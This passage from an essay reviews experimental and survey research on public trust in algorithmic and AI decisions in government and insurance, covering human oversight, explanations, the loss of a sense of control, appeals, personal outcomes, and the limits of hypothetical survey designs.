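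The effect of an overseer may partly reflect how Waldman and Martin worded the alternatives. Some participants read that the organisation "does not notify citizens or provide oversight", which invites disapproval. The descriptions of human decision-makers had no such sentence, so it is hard to interpret the finding that supervised software scored higher on average (8.9) than people (−8.7).

The human's role in a decision also affects how fair people think it is. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) compared four arrangements for predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants considered it fairest when a person made the decision using an algorithm's prediction as additional information, and least fair when the algorithm decided alone. Their ratings for a person working without software and a person who usually followed the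 software were fairly similar and fell in between. These differences arose partly because participants expected some arrangements to be more accurate than others.

This result complicates the view that human involvement is a safeguard. Participants were told whether the human had really deliberated or had signed almost automatically, but a patient who receives a letter signed by a doctor cannot tell whether the doctor studied the file before signing.

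Other research suggests that people don't always accept less automation as the stakes rise. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study by Araujo and colleagues in which participants judged algorithms fairer than people when the consequences were severe, such as criminal charges. They also cite Nagtegaal, who found that public employees preferred human decisions for complex tasks that are hard to quantify and algorithms for simpler ones. Complexity may explain some of the disagreement between studies, because serious decisions are often also complex. Someone may want a person to assess a disabled patient's needs but be content for a camera to measure a car's speed, even if the fine is large.

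A British experiment on visas and parking permits supports this explanation. People generally accepted a system more when humans were more involved, but for parking permits they preferred to limit officials' discretion. Accuracy and cost affected acceptance more than the human role did. People who tell pollsters they insist on human involvement may therefore accept less of it when they have to weigh it against accuracy.

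### When people distrust the human alternative

Surveys on whether people want AI to decide usually don't specify who would decide instead, and the answer can depend on who that is. In *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, Miller and Keiser (2021) asked Black and White Americans to choose between a police officer and a red-light camera at a dangerous junction. Participants read the same invented news story, with a photograph of either two Black officers or two White officers.

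According to *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, a research summary from Université Laval, 43% of Black participants preferred the camera after seeing a photograph of Black officers, and 59% did after seeing White officers. The photograph made no significant difference to White participants. Fear of a search may be one reason for the difference among Black participants. Of those who saw White officers, 36% ranked the likelihood of a search among the two most important factors in judging fairness, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers.

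The experiment ran in December 2019 with only 116 Black participants, about 58 per photograph, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A later experiment found that Americans, and especially racial minorities, preferred minority officials to AI. When the only human available was from another racial group, minority participants had no clear preference between that official and AI. This suggests that some support for automation reflects what people think of the existing staff. A police force that bought cameras because Black residents preferred them to its officers would still have to address the reasons for that preference.

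Similarly, participants in experiments on sharing scarce resources preferred a human to make the decision, even though they valued impartiality and believed that AI was more capable of it than people. After researchers reminded them of human biases, they preferred AI. *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, 2024) describes autonomous technology as "a compelling alternative to humans" for this work. That is hard to reconcile with the Rutgers survey, in which only a tiny minority would let AI make the final decision on medical priority, unless survey respondents were picturing a careful doctor and the reminder of bias made participants picture a biased one.

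Either reminder can mislead. Someone who hears only about biased officials may forget that software can learn the same bias from their decisions. A fair test of public opinion would tell people the measured errors of both the officials and the software.

### Do explanations increase trust?

People tend to trust a decision more when they receive reasons for it, though the effect depends on the kind of explanation and the setting. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) compared two forms of openness, accessibility (outsiders can examine the algorithm) and explainability (people learn how it reached a result). Participants read about either a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud.

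Explanations affected trust more than access did. They also partly increased trust in the official who worked with the algorithm, so people did not judge the software separately from the person using it. But the results differed between the experiment's two situations, a visa decision, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of fraud, where they have much more. An explanation that satisfies people in a routine case may therefore not be enough in a contested one.

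Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the experiment in China in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*. Explanations again increased trust, but whether experts could inspect the algorithm also mattered. The entry for *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* in FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as mixed. It is therefore too early to conclude that the public does not care about expert access.

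*Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) surveyed nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about six AI systems, including ones for health, finance and public services. Everyone read a neutral description, and some also read a non-technical explanation. The explanation made people slightly more willing to delegate decisions, mainly by improving their attitude to the system, but worries about privacy remained.

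*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one with 1,005 participants, on police software that gives recommendations to citizens. Every type of explanation tested increased trust. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, an empty explanation could increase trust nearly as much as a useful one. An insurer that wants fewer complaints could take advantage of this, which is a good reason to judge explanations by whether they help people find mistakes.

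### Control and the chance to appeal

Automation can raise trust in government while making citizens feel less in control of it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested this with 1,198 British adults in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Each participant read three accounts of government work, on tax, welfare benefits and bail. Human officials did the work in some accounts, while in others AI did routine parts of it and brought advantages such as greater efficiency.

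Some of the accounts of AI included a warning that the government could become dependent on AI and lose its human expertise, that people might be unable to challenge AI's decisions fully, or that AI's reasoning was hard to examine. The table gives average answers on a seven-point scale.

| Account of the work | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI, with its benefits | about 4.50 |
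| AI, with benefits and a warning about dependency | 5.43 |
| AI, with benefits and a warning about challenging decisions | 5.36 |
| AI, with benefits and a warning about opacity | 5.43 |

Trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 when people read only about AI's benefits. When people read any of the three warnings, trust fell below the level for human officials. At least 65% of the people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

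Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". A government introduces AI, services improve and people approve, so it introduces more. Later, people notice that officials can no longer do the work themselves or that nobody can reverse a mistake, and trust falls. The experiment makes this plausible, but it showed different descriptions to people on the same day rather than following them over time. The warnings stood in for what citizens might learn over several years.

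The wording of the questions partly explains the rise in trust. One of the two statements used to measure it was that the government can be trusted to make "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that AI made services more efficient. The warnings about AI also had no human equivalent, since nobody read that officials can be hard to question too, or that a department may depend on a few experienced staff. The experiment therefore shows that people dislike being unable to understand or challenge power, but not how much more they dislike this when software makes the decisions.

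It also tested only the threat of losing an appeal. To find out whether a better appeal would restore trust, an agency would have to offer one and compare the results. Tyler's research on fair treatment suggests that a better appeal might help, although the police trials found smaller effects on legitimacy than on behaviour.

### Decisions that go in people's favour

People also judge a decision-maker by what they personally get. Most of the experiments above described decisions about other people, but researchers at the University of Portsmouth and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition used participants' real earnings. In their study, which Live Science covers in *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, pairs of participants earned money from three tasks, and a human or an AI then redistributed it between them.

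University of Portsmouth's *Ruled by robots* reports that more than 60% of participants chose an AI over a human to decide how money was divided, but they were less satisfied with the AI's decisions and considered them less fair. Their ratings depended mainly on their own financial interest and their ideas of fairness. They tolerated reasonable departures from what they considered ideal, but reacted very badly to a division that followed no recognised principle of fairness.

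The preference people state before a decision can therefore differ from how they judge it afterward. A policyholder may accept automated pricing until their premium rises. This is also a problem for firms that cite customer satisfaction as evidence of legitimacy, because software that approves nearly every request will please nearly every customer, including those approved by mistake.

In an experiment on automated decisions by companies, people considered a decision more legitimate when its outcome was good. When the outcome was bad, only particularly strong oversight made the decision seem more legitimate. Neither good outcomes nor oversight made up for the use of morally dubious factors such as race. This could be a problem for clinical models that include race to help Black patients, since people may object to the use of race before they learn what it does.

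### What hypothetical questions leave out

Few of these studies observed people who were subject to a real AI decision. In the review by Biały and colleagues, nearly 60% of the publications relied on surveys and another 12% on survey experiments. Participants typically spent a few minutes reading a description. They knew that software was involved and sometimes how often it was wrong, while real patients and suspects often know neither.

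The descriptions also leave out what people have at stake. Someone who says parole should always be a human decision may feel differently after waiting months for a hearing, and someone who approves of automated fraud checks may change their mind when an insurer stops paying their claim. The bias could run in either direction, so researchers cannot simply adjust the figures.

Many experiments recruit people from online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers complete small paid tasks. Random assignment allows a fair comparison between the groups, but their average level of acceptance may differ from the public's. Waldman and Martin acknowledge that their sample was not designed to be nationally representative. Their finding that oversight matters more for parole than for potholes is therefore more reliable than any estimate from their ratings of how many Americans would accept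 automated parole.

People can behave differently in real settings. At an Alibaba warehouse, some workers received their lists of items to collect from a computer terminal and others from a manager. Those who used the terminal considered the lists fairer and worked almost 20% more efficiently. Collecting items is very different from losing medical cover, but the experiment measured what people did as well as what they said.

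An insurer or public agency could run a comparable test on refusals. It could randomly vary whether the letter explains the decision, names the person who reviewed it and includes a simple appeal form, then count how many people appeal and how many win. A fall in appeals could mean people were satisfied or had given up, so independent doctors would have to check a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.
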